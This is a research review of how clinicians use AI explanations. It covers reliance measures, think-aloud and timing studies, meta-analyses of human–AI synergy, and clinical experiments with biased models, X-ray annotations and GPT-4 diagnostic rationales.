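The agreement fraction can make people look reliant on an AI when they are deciding independently. Suppose a doctor is right in 65% of yes-or-no cases and an AI in 73%, and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right in about 47% of cases and both wrong in about 9%, so they will agree about 57% of the time even if the doctor never looks at the AI's advice.

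Weight of advice suits numerical decisions such as doses:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final answer}-\text{first answer}}{\text{advice}-\text{first answer}}$$

If a doctor plans to give 10 units of a drug, sees a recommendation of 20 and settles on 14, the weight is 4/10, or 0.4. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it completely. A higher weight is an improvement only when the recommended dose is better than her own.

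Questionnaire answers can differ from behaviour, partly because a questionnaire usually asks for one overall opinion at the end of a session, whereas people decide case by case whether to rely on a system. People also tend to overestimate how well they understand how something works, and an explanation can strengthen that impression. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, cite this tendency as a reason for caution about self-reported trust and satisfaction. They also cite a 2020 experiment in which people's opinions of explanations did not predict how well they performed when using them.

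Clinicians can also appreciate an explanation without acting on it. Gambetti and colleagues describe a cardiology study in which explanations made clinicians more confident about predictions of a dangerous heart rhythm but did not change their decisions. The explanations would have seemed successful if judged only by a questionnaire, even though patients would have received the same treatment.

### What clinicians do with explanations

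Naiseh and colleagues studied how clinicians use explanations by watching 16 doctors and pharmacists from British oncology departments work with a mock-up of a prescribing tool. Each participant thought aloud while working through ten cases. In each case, the tool recommended confirming or rejecting a prescription and gave one of five kinds of explanation. Some of the recommendations were wrong. The researchers counted a behaviour as an error only if it occurred with all five kinds of explanation, so the errors they report don't come from one badly designed format.

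Many participants made their decisions without reading the explanation properly. Some were not curious about it or felt it slowed their work. Others found it too long, too repetitive or too remote from their clinical work. One pharmacist said she had not been interested because she did not expect to learn anything new. That is reasonable for a busy expert, but it meant she could not have used the explanation to catch a mistake. In interviews afterwards, participants could not always remember the explanations they had skipped.

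Participants who did read the explanations often misapplied them. Some misunderstood them and drew the wrong conclusion, or thought they understood the system better than they did. Others lost interest in the details as the explanations became familiar, even though a session lasted only about an hour. One doctor was suspicious and wondered whether an experienced pharmacist had ever checked the tool's output.

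Several participants searched the explanation for whatever supported their first opinion, which undermines the idea that an explanation acts as a check. For example, a sepsis alert might list a high lactate level, fast breathing and low blood pressure. A doctor who already suspects sepsis could take the lactate as confirmation, and a colleague who believes the patient is bleeding internally could find support in the same three signs, without either of them testing their opinion against the explanation.

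Experienced clinicians may even choose explanations that match what they already believe. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* reports interviews with critical care staff who saw explanations from different methods. A senior neonatal doctor preferred the one that "fits with my ground truth". This fit makes the explanation plausible but not necessarily faithful to the model. Other interviewees were more open to correction, and a senior doctor who treats adults said that a plausible explanation would be a reason to think again.

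Clinicians sometimes accept only part of a recommendation. Gambetti and colleagues summarise a study in which 24 intensive care clinicians used a system that recommended sepsis treatments. Explanations made the system seem more useful to the clinicians, but they responded to its recommendations in different ways. Some ignored them, some relied on them, and some considered them alongside other evidence. Others negotiated, meaning they weighed the parts of a recommendation and acted on some of them. A doctor might give the recommended drug but at a lower dose. A measure that counts only acceptance and rejection would misclassify such a doctor. Partial acceptance also produces treatments that neither the doctor nor the system would have chosen alone.

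The thinking-aloud study shows what can go wrong, but 16 participants are too few to show how often it does, or whether explanations make advice more persuasive. In *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023) gave 41 medical practitioners clinical scenarios with several kinds of explanation. According to Rosenbacke, participants found similar past cases and counterfactual explanations easier to understand, but did not consider the system more competent because of them. They accepted recommendations more readily when these came with an explanation, and the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

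The sample was small, and all the participants already used clinical decision software frequently, so the size of the effect could differ among new users. But the result fits the behaviour in the earlier study. A pharmacist who sees that a reason is given but doesn't examine it may feel reassured without being able to spot a mistake.

### Reading time and mental effort

Spillner and colleagues measured how long people spent on AI advice. Their 283 participants, recruited online, looked at the records of 15 university students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and answered again. Some saw no explanation, while the others saw the importance of each factor as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text. Participants spent less than five seconds on the second step in 44.8% of cases.

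The researchers also hid an instruction in one of the explanations, telling participants to choose the incorrect answer. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. The test was harsher than the researchers intended because it came in the easiest case, where all the participants had already chosen the answer that the AI then suggested, so they had little reason to read on. Across the whole study, participants took about half as long over their second answer when the AI agreed with them as when it did not.

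Clinicians pay the most attention to an AI's explanations when they disagree with its conclusion, although the disagreement has already warned them of a possible error. This habit saves time, but it rarely helps them catch errors that they and the AI both make. If a radiologist and an AI overlook the same tumour, their agreement gives her no reason to study the heat map, even if it shows that the AI relied on the wrong part of the lung.

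The explanation's format affected both response time and persuasion, although all three formats conveyed the same information. Second answers took 1.9 times as long with highlighting as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart and 4.0 times as long with the text. When the AI disagreed with someone's first answer, the text multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's suggestion by about 6.5 and the bar chart by about 4.9, while highlighting had no clear effect. These odds estimates are very imprecise (the confidence interval for text runs from about 2 to 22), but the two formats that took longest were also the most persuasive.

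Text explanations persuaded participants without AI experience almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. These participants switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one in 76.7% of cases, and from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 73.3%. Digital Health Insights reports a similar problem with diagnoses from images, where explanations written by a language model often made participants more confident whether or not the AI was correct.

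People who took under two seconds over their final answer were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took over twenty seconds. Hard cases probably take longer and produce more errors, so the gap does not mean that reading does harm, but a long pause is not proof of a careful check.

Timing also cannot show what a person was reading. Eye-tracking can record which parts of a screen people look at, but Spillner and colleagues worry about asking participants to install it, because people who know that researchers are tracking their eyes may read more carefully than usual.

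These participants were lay people with nothing at stake, and a doctor deciding on a treatment might read more attentively. Raees and Papangelis cite work in which people relied less blindly on AI for tasks where a correct answer was worth the effort, such as an email to a boss, than for tasks such as judging the mood of a tweet. But unlike participants in a paid online study, a hospital doctor is interrupted and has other patients.

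Suppose a hospital pharmacist checks 120 prescriptions a day and normally spends five seconds on the software's advice for each. If a written explanation quadruples that time, as it did in the student experiment, she spends an extra 15 seconds per prescription, or half an hour a day. A hospital that adds explanations without allowing for that time should expect her to skip most of them.

Explanations can demand mental effort as well as time. Gambetti and colleagues found that they frequently increased clinicians' cognitive load. In the 2023 prescribing study, several interviewees were reluctant to use the tool because some explanations took so much effort to understand. Explanations shown as images can have the same effect. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* lists visual clutter as a drawback of saliency maps and favours displays that clarify why a model is certain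 or uncertain.

Half of the 14 critical care interviewees saw explanations as a way to relieve cognitive overload or prompt safety checks. One junior nurse wanted something that could sort through the information and indicate a clear direction. An explanation that summarises a crowded chart could do this, but a list of how much each input contributed to the prediction adds to her reading if she has to compare it with the chart. Researchers have mostly used questionnaires to find out which effect is larger. Only 5 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured mental demand, and all 5 relied on participants' own ratings.

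### Remedies and what they cost the user

People often accept advice without examining it, so designers have looked for ways to make them think first, an approach called cognitive forcing. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the measures that improved appropriate reliance. Showing similar cases, feature attributions or the AI's uncertainty alone did not improve it. However, nearly all the participants were lay people, so these results are only a starting point for hospitals.

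The best-tested design makes users commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Spillner and colleagues summarise three earlier experiments. Green and Chen found in 2019 that deciding first improved the joint performance of people and AI. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing methods, including this one, reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them less. Fogliato and colleagues reported in 2022, from a study of clinical imaging, that people who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI.

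Less agreement with an AI helps only if people reject its right advice less often than its wrong advice. In the student experiment, all 283 participants answered before seeing the AI's advice. They switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong, and only 48% of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right. Participants who had spent longer on their first answer were less likely to abandon it, which suggests that deciding first can make people attached to their errors.

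Recording an opinion before seeing the AI's adds more time in some jobs than in others. A radiologist has to read the scan anyway, so it adds little. With a sepsis alert, a nurse would have to assess every patient before the software could warn her about one, which would defeat the purpose of the alert.

**Required confirmation.** Naiseh and colleagues propose friction, a deliberate obstacle that makes clinicians confirm a decision before it takes effect. *AI Triage in Primary Care* similarly proposes a compulsory prompt in unusual high-risk cases, for software that sorts patients by urgency. Both are design proposals without experimental results. A prompt that appears every time may not work, because participants in the prescribing study lost interest in explanations within ten cases and would probably learn to click through a confirmation box just as fast. A prompt that appears only in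 dangerous cases would stay noticeable, but the software would have to recognise those cases, and it may miss the ones where it is wrong with high confidence.

**Evidence for competing answers.** Some systems show support for more than one diagnosis, so that the clinician has to weigh them. Gambetti and colleagues describe a 2025 test of one such system, Judicial AI, in which 16 spine surgeons, radiologists and other specialists looked for fractures in 18 difficult X-rays. The system highlighted the regions of each image that supported the different diagnoses. Accuracy and confidence improved, especially among experienced users, while less experienced users found the system more mentally demanding. The test was small, but its results are discouraging for efforts to use explanations to support beginners.

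**Shorter explanations.** Eight doctors who helped Naiseh and colleagues redesign the prescribing tool wanted a brief summary first, with details underneath, and related factors, such as everything about smoking, grouped under one value. Two wanted to hide every factor with less than a 15% influence on the system's reasoning. Hiding these factors would make the display quicker to read, but it could conceal a small contribution from a factor that should have played no part, such as a patient's postcode. In *Evaluating Explanation Performance for Clinical Decision Support Systems for Non-imaging Data*, Roychowdhury, Lanfranchi and Mazumdar describe the underlying conflict, in which a faithful explanation may be too complex to use and a more plausible one may misrepresent the model.

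Clinicians sometimes prefer longer explanations. In a 2025 experiment that Gambetti and colleagues summarise, 63 surgeons and physicians used a tool that predicts how much blood a patient will need in chest surgery. They saw the prediction alone, the prediction with a SHAP chart, or both with an explanation in clinical terms. The longest version received the most trust, satisfaction and acceptance. But in a 2024 study, 12 radiographers preferred a simple yes-or-no result to heat maps, which often led to disagreement. A longer explanation may be worthwhile if it translates numbers into clinical language, but greater acceptance does not show that clinicians are judging well, and persuasive text was the problem in the student experiment.

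Letting users open an explanation when they want one adds almost no work in routine cases. Making people ask has some experimental support from Buçinca and colleagues, who found it in a study where one of the designs withheld the AI's advice until participants requested it. In a clinic, however, the people who most need the explanation may not open it, because they lack curiosity or believe they already understand the system. Software that records the clinician's first answer could instead open the explanation automatically whenever that answer differs from the AI's. This would match how people already divide their attention, but mistakes that the clinician and the AI share would still go unexamined.

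**Training and experience.** Tun recommends comprehensive training, and Naiseh and colleagues include it among their design principles. The student experiment roughly indicates what familiarity with AI might achieve. When the AI was wrong, participants with experience of AI switched to its answer in 32.3% of cases, compared with 40.2% for those without. They also switched less often when it was right, in 47.1% of cases compared with 51.0%. They were slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but much of the difference was general scepticism. Training would have to teach clinicians when a particular system tends to fail, because a general warning that AI makes mistakes could lead them to reject good advice too.

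## Effects on decision accuracy across all studies

Individual experiments have produced mixed results on whether explanations make people's decisions more accurate. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), participants made two-choice predictions either alone, with an AI's predictions, or with an AI's predictions and explanations. The AI's predictions tended to help, but adding explanations brought no particular improvement. Haag describes three experiments in which explanations made people more accurate at judging whether mushrooms were edible. In a lending game, however, explanations sometimes led people to rely too much on incorrect predictions, and they did worse than people who saw the predictions alone.

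Haag's meta-analysis pooled 33 studies from 27 articles and found that explanations produced only a small average gain in decision accuracy. Removing outliers hardly changed that gain.

### The gain over a prediction alone

| Comparison | Participants | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) | Without outlying results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanation against no support | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.40 (0.21 to 0.60) |
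| AI with explanation against AI-only | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.16) |

If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these figures mean that an AI with explanations would raise average accuracy by about 5 points, with the explanations contributing roughly 1 of those points. Someone making 100 decisions would get about one more right because of the explanations.

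An effect this small also helps explain why single experiments disagree. An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a g of 0.09. One with a few hundred participants will usually miss the effect, and if it does find a significant benefit, chance has probably made the estimate too large.

In 2022, Schemmer and colleagues published the first meta-analysis of how explanations affect decision accuracy, covering nine articles. According to Haag, they too found that people did better with an AI and explanations than with no support, but that the gain over AI advice without explanations was small and not statistically significant. Haag covered three times as many articles and still estimated a small gain from adding explanations.

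Even the pooled gain of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study with a standard checklist for randomised trials, which covers problems such as poorly documented randomisation, excluded participants and selective reporting. The gain over AI-only advice was 0.05 in studies at low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Only four of the 33 studies were at high risk, so the 0.28 is uncertain. Without them, the pooled gain was 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, and no longer differed reliably from zero. The low-risk studies should get the most weight, and their interval (−0.04 to 0.14) is also compatible with no benefit.

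The comparison with unaided people shows no such pattern, as studies at low risk of bias reported a somewhat larger benefit (0.62) than those with some concerns (0.37). The evidence that AI advice helps people is therefore much stronger than the evidence that explaining the advice helps them.

Haag also compared types of explanation. Relative to AI-only advice, the estimated effect was 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) for feature attributions, 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) for example-based explanations, and −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) for counterfactual explanations. Only the estimate for feature attributions differs reliably from zero. The data don't support ranking them above the other types, because the three intervals overlap heavily and chance could easily produce differences of this size (p = 0.49). The estimates are also too imprecise to show that all types work equally well. The interval for counterfactuals,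 for example, includes both a modest benefit and a modest harm.

Haag suggests that an explanation's effect depends on how well it suits the task, an idea known as cognitive fit theory. A counterfactual could help someone explore how to change an outcome, but in a quick yes-or-no classification it may only give them more to read. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not measure fit, so it could not test the idea.

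In the comparison with AI-only advice, sampling error accounts for only about half of the variation in results, so the effect itself varies somewhat between experiments. When Haag removed five outliers from the 68 results, sampling error accounted for about 85% of the remaining variation. Most of the experiments are therefore consistent with a similar, very small effect, while a few unusual conditions produced much larger gains or losses.

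The pooled studies cover a narrow range of decisions. All of them scored answers as right or wrong, and Haag excluded experiments that showed people explanations only after a task, to help them learn for the next one. Of the 33 studies, three concerned medical decisions, three concerned mushrooms, and none concerned a decision about a pupil. The results give a hospital reason to doubt promises of large gains, but it can't use them to predict how a particular explanation will affect its radiologists' decisions.

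### Why the combination often does worse than the AI alone

Haag's comparisons don't show whether the person should be making the decision at all. If an AI is right more often than the person it advises, letting the person decide may reduce accuracy. Researchers call it human-AI synergy when a person with AI does better than either one alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by a g of 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

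Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to synergy, and suggested that researchers give both less attention. Their evidence is weaker than Haag's because they compared experiments that had explanations with different experiments that didn't, whereas Haag compared groups within the same experiment. The two analyses also share some studies, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation.

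Synergy depended strongly on who was better alone. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by a g of 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and the same level of AI accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
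|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the bird task, participants must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors. In the hotel review task, they changed more of the AI's right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI's advice. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for judging whether the AI has made a mistake.

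A little algebra shows how much judgement a person needs. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy $a$. The person overrides a share $w$ of its wrong answers, which corrects them, and a share $s$ of its right answers, which spoils them. Then

$$\text{accuracy together}=a(1-s)+(1-a)w$$

This is higher than $a$ only if

$$\frac{w}{s}>\frac{a}{1-a}$$

When an AI is right 73% of the time, a person must be at least 2.7 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one to avoid lowering accuracy. That ratio rises to 19 when the AI is 95% accurate and to 99 when it is 99% accurate. A doctor who overrides 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones would raise accuracy from 73% to 76.5% with the first AI, but lower it from 95% to 87.5% with the second, because the second makes fewer errors for her to correct and gives more right answers that she could wrongly override.

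An explanation that only makes advice more persuasive lowers both $w$ and $s$. If the AI is very accurate, this can raise the combined accuracy, but only by bringing it closer to the AI's own accuracy.

If this argument is right, synergy becomes harder to reach as models improve, unless people improve too or can easily spot the errors that remain. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, give a first indication for newer systems. They pooled 420 papers on generative AI, hardly any of which were in their earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). This shortfall has persisted, but it is unclear whether it has grown. The estimate is larger than in 2024, but the intervals overlap and it shrinks to −0.20 without outlying experiments.

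Few of the new experiments can be used to test for synergy, because only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a measurement of the AI alone. AI agents searched for studies, selected them and extracted the data. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures need independent confirmation.

*AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This seems to conflict with the 2024 result on explanations, which came from experiments with mostly older kinds of AI. The *AutoAnalysis* finding also rests on a comparison between experiments, and those with explanations may have had better models or easier tasks. The analysis tested many characteristics without correcting for multiple comparisons, and it reports no effect of explanations on synergy.

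These results do not show that people should always step aside when an AI is more accurate. Average accuracy treats all errors alike, and a doctor who adds several harmless errors but prevents a fatal one may be well worth having. In many settings, the law or professional ethics also requires a person to decide. What matters then is whether that person decides better with the AI than without it, and people did so in all of these meta-analyses.

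How people and AI share the work may matter more than what the AI explains. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but the interval from −0.42 to 0.87 is too wide to support much of a conclusion. *AutoAnalysis* also linked a division of labour to greater synergy, though again only by comparing different experiments.

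### Learning whether the advice was right

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, replied that the experiments had given people little chance to learn. They reviewed the experiments' designs in the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis. Participants typically made about 30 decisions in a single session, and only 10 of the 74 studies told them which answers had been correct.

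Without feedback, people can hardly learn which explanations are a reason to doubt the system's output. A doctor who finds out which sepsis alerts were false might learn that alerts driven mainly by lactate are often wrong when the patient has just had a seizure, because a seizure itself raises lactate. She could then use the list of factors behind an alert to help judge whether to believe it.

Berger and colleagues sorted the results by whether participants had received feedback and explanations. The table shows their estimates of synergy, with 95% intervals in brackets. A negative number means the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

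| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Without explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

Among studies with explanations, the data were about 21 times as likely if feedback was related to synergy as if it wasn't. Among studies without explanations, there was no evidence that feedback mattered. One would expect this pattern if feedback teaches people how to use explanations. But the interval for the most favourable combination (+0.30) includes zero, so even that combination has not been shown to produce synergy.

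The −0.31 measures how far people with an explained AI fell short of the better performer. It doesn't show that explanations caused harm, because it doesn't compare these people with people who had the same AI without explanations, and its interval overlaps with the one for studies that had neither explanations nor feedback.

The larger problem is that no study in the analysis varied feedback experimentally. The studies that provided it may also have differed from the rest in their tasks, participants or AI systems. If they happened to use AIs that were no better than the participants, for example, synergy would be higher in those studies whether or not anyone learned from the feedback, because synergy depends strongly on the relative ability of the human and the AI.

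With so few studies, such a coincidence is quite possible. Five publications combined feedback with explanations, and one of them, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), provides 36 of the 65 results that Berger and colleagues list for the five. Its experiments used an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. The statistical model allows for correlation between results from the same experiment, but it can't make up for having so few independent experiments.

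If feedback works by teaching people when to rely on the AI, they should do better in later decisions than in the first few. Evidence of such learning would strengthen the case, but only three of the ten studies looked at how people's use of the AI changed during the task, and the others reported averages. Feedback is evidently not always enough to make explanations useful, since Berger and colleagues list the 2020 experiment that found no particular benefit from explanations among the studies with feedback.

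A convincing test would randomly assign people to four groups, with or without explanations and with or without feedback, and give all of them the same cases and the same AI. If explanations helped only the people who received feedback, that would support Berger and colleagues' theory of why the results have been poor. The theory is promising enough to justify the experiment, but it remains unconfirmed until studies repeatedly find this pattern.

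Feedback is also harder to provide in a hospital than in an online experiment. A dermatologist receives laboratory results only for the moles she decides to remove, so she may never hear about the melanomas that she and the AI both missed. If a nurse acts on a sepsis alert and the patient recovers, she can't tell whether the treatment worked or the alert was false. Hospitals could instead let staff practise on past cases with known outcomes. All 370 results came from laboratory or online settings, so they can't show whether such practice would carry over to a ward.

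Explanations may have some use without feedback if people see them before they start work. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments. In one, 149 German estate agents predicted apartment prices, and in the other, 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. For each case, participants either made the prediction themselves or delegated it to an AI without seeing its answer. In a randomly chosen half of the conditions, participants first saw charts and examples showing how the AI generally weighed each factor. Nobody received feedback during the task.

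Participants who had seen the charts judged their own ability more accurately and delegated more often and more effectively. The benefit arose mainly when the AI's logic differed from their own, which made overconfident people less sure of themselves. An estate agent who learns that the AI gives great weight to something she has always ignored may reasonably question her own estimates. She then only has to decide which cases to hand over to the AI, rather than find the error in a particular recommendation, a task that explanations have mostly failed to make easier.

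## Clinical experiments with correct and incorrect AI advice

In pooled studies, explanations led to roughly one extra correct decision in a hundred, but that average combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. To show whether explanations help in both cases, clinical experiments must report accuracy separately for correct and incorrect advice.

### Explanations of a biased model

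Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave clinicians bad AI advice on purpose. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways) was the cause. They diagnosed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. About half of the clinicians also saw saliency maps, drawn as heat maps over the X-rays.

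The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as very likely in patients aged 80 or over. For one patient who did not have pneumonia, the heat map highlighted bones outside the lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age. The heat map faithfully showed what the model had relied on and gave clinicians the information they needed to reject the prediction, but some still diagnosed pneumonia.

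Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without the AI. The table shows how much the AI changed this figure, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, heat maps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians had lost. The interval for that recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps may have reversed more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse. They clearly did not prevent it, since clinicians who saw them still did much worse than clinicians working alone.

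According to Sarah Jabbour, a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it implies. The clinician must know that the colours mark what drove the prediction, and then conclude that a model relying on bones is not detecting pneumonia. Someone who takes the colours for a slightly inaccurate map of the disease will miss the warning. This matters for regulation because the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

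Whether the model helps overall depends on how often it goes wrong. On these estimates, predictions without heat maps would raise overall accuracy only if fewer than about a fifth of them were as bad as the biased model's (2.9 ÷ 14.2). With heat maps, the limit would be about a third (4.4 ÷ 13.5), though the difference could easily be due to chance. A real bias would also affect some wards far more than others, so a model that wrongly associates age with pneumonia could be useful in a general hospital and harmful in a geriatric unit.

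### Specialists and non-specialists

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, ran the study mentioned earlier in which X-ray annotations helped doctors who were not radiologists. The doctors received written findings and a diagnosis for each of eight chest X-rays. This advice supposedly came from either an AI or an experienced radiologist, but a senior radiologist had prepared all of it, including arrows pointing to the area on which the diagnosis was based. Each doctor saw some X-rays with arrows and some without, and the analysis covered six of the eight cases.

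Arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the 106 radiologists (p = 0.120). This is weak evidence that explanations help non-specialists but not specialists, because the estimated effect was also positive for radiologists and the main analysis did not test whether the benefit differed between the groups. Radiologists also had little room to improve, since they were right 94.6% of the time with annotated advice labelled as coming from an AI. On the hardest X-ray, the arrows seemed to help them too.

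Doctors in this experiment accepted or rejected the suggested diagnosis, and because all the advice was correct, accepting it always counted as accurate. The results would have looked the same whether the arrows helped doctors see the disease or only made them more likely to accept advice. Gaube and colleagues used only correct advice to test an ideal case. They note that doctors in their previous study, which used the same X-rays, often failed to reject wrong advice.

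A 2022 experiment gave 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, advice on eight chest X-rays. The advice was wrong for two of the X-rays. The physicians believed that it came from an AI, but radiologists had prepared it. Half of the design used local explanations, which were boxes around the suspicious areas of the patient's X-ray. The other half used what the researchers called global explanations. These showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found it similar to the patient's, so they resembled example-based explanations.

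| Physicians' accuracy | Boxes on the patient's X-ray | Typical X-ray for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes had a clear advantage when the advice was right. When it was wrong, physicians were right only about a quarter of the time with either explanation, and the small difference between the two may be due to chance. Physicians also agreed with the advice faster when they saw boxes, whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that the boxes encouraged them to accept it without much checking. Their confidence in their diagnoses was about the same with both explanations, so they probably did not notice the effect. Because every physician saw one explanation or the other, the experiment can't show whether either was better than none.

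Explanations can help specialists. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those with an explainable AI had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only the AI's output, a difference of 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3). Both groups detected disease at the same rate, 90.4%, so the improvement must have come from X-rays without lesions, where the figures imply that the share of correct answers rose from about 68% to 77%. In practice, radiologists would call back fewer healthy people for further scans but would not find more cancers.

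In another trial, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, reports that they were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. Expertise alone therefore doesn't predict who will benefit from an explanation. It also matters whether the explanation includes something the specialist would not have seen herself.

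Explanations can look more useful than they are when a study compares explained AI advice with a method that doesn't use AI. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* provides good evidence that the AI's advice helped but hardly any that explaining it did, although the title suggests a benefit from explanations. The 121 participants identified around 60% of the infected patients with the AI's help and only 10% with a standard clinical scoring rule. Their results were almost the same whether they saw the contribution of each symptom, similar cases, or just figures on the AI's general performance.

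### Confidence and accuracy in melanoma diagnosis

A doctor's confidence can rise without a matching rise in accuracy. In their 2024 melanoma experiment, Chanda and colleagues used an AI that explained its diagnoses in dermatologists' own terms, and its explanations agreed closely with the dermatologists'. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* puts the number of participating clinicians at 116. They were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more when its advice came with explanations than when the same kind of advice came without them. Chanda and colleagues' summary of their findings does not claim a comparable gain in accuracy.

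Chanda and colleagues' 2025 study, which also tracked eye movements, did find a gain in accuracy, the 2.8 points mentioned earlier. Each dermatologist assessed 16 images, so this amounts to less than half an additional correct diagnosis per dermatologist. The dermatologists' eyes paused more often when a mole was difficult and when the dermatologists disagreed with the AI, which fits the finding that people examine advice mainly when it contradicts them.

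Higher confidence is valuable when a dermatologist correctly judges a mole to be harmless, because she can reassure the patient without removing it. If the mole is actually a melanoma, her confidence is dangerous because it may keep her from ordering a biopsy. Average confidence ratings combine these cases, so it would be more useful to report confidence separately for correct and incorrect diagnoses. A good explanation would raise confidence in correct diagnoses without raising it in incorrect ones.

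### Written rationales from language models

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of written rationales among radiologists. The researchers randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real patients, using a brief description and at least one CT or MRI image for each, and typed the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

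One patient, a 59-year-old woman, had a painful eye that had been blind for years, a mass behind it and tumours in her liver. The plain output gave a probable diagnosis of eye cancer that had spread, with little reasoning. The step-by-step rationale covered the blindness, the mass and the liver tumours, and ended with a diagnosis of melanoma of the eye that had spread. The third format, a differential diagnosis, listed five possible diseases in order of likelihood, with a short comment on each. It put metastatic carcinoma first and left out melanoma, the correct answer.

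Radiologists given step-by-step rationales were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone (5.3 to 19.2), 7.2 points more accurate than those given the plain output (0.3 to 14.2), and 9.7 points more accurate than those given the list (3.2 to 16.3). The comparison with the plain output best isolates the value of the rationale, though even that output sometimes included a few words of reasoning. This comparison also gave the least certain result. After adjustment for differences between the radiologists, such as experience and computer skills, the gain was 7.0 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 14.9 (p = 0.081).

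Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise the model's errors. When the results are split by whether the advice was right or wrong, they support this claim only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list.

| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Followed GPT-4 when it was right | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain output | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
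| List of five diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step rationale | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges reflect whether GPT-4's explanation was correct, which the researchers judged separately from the diagnosis. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with a step-by-step rationale as with the plain output, so the rationale's advantage came from cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis was right.

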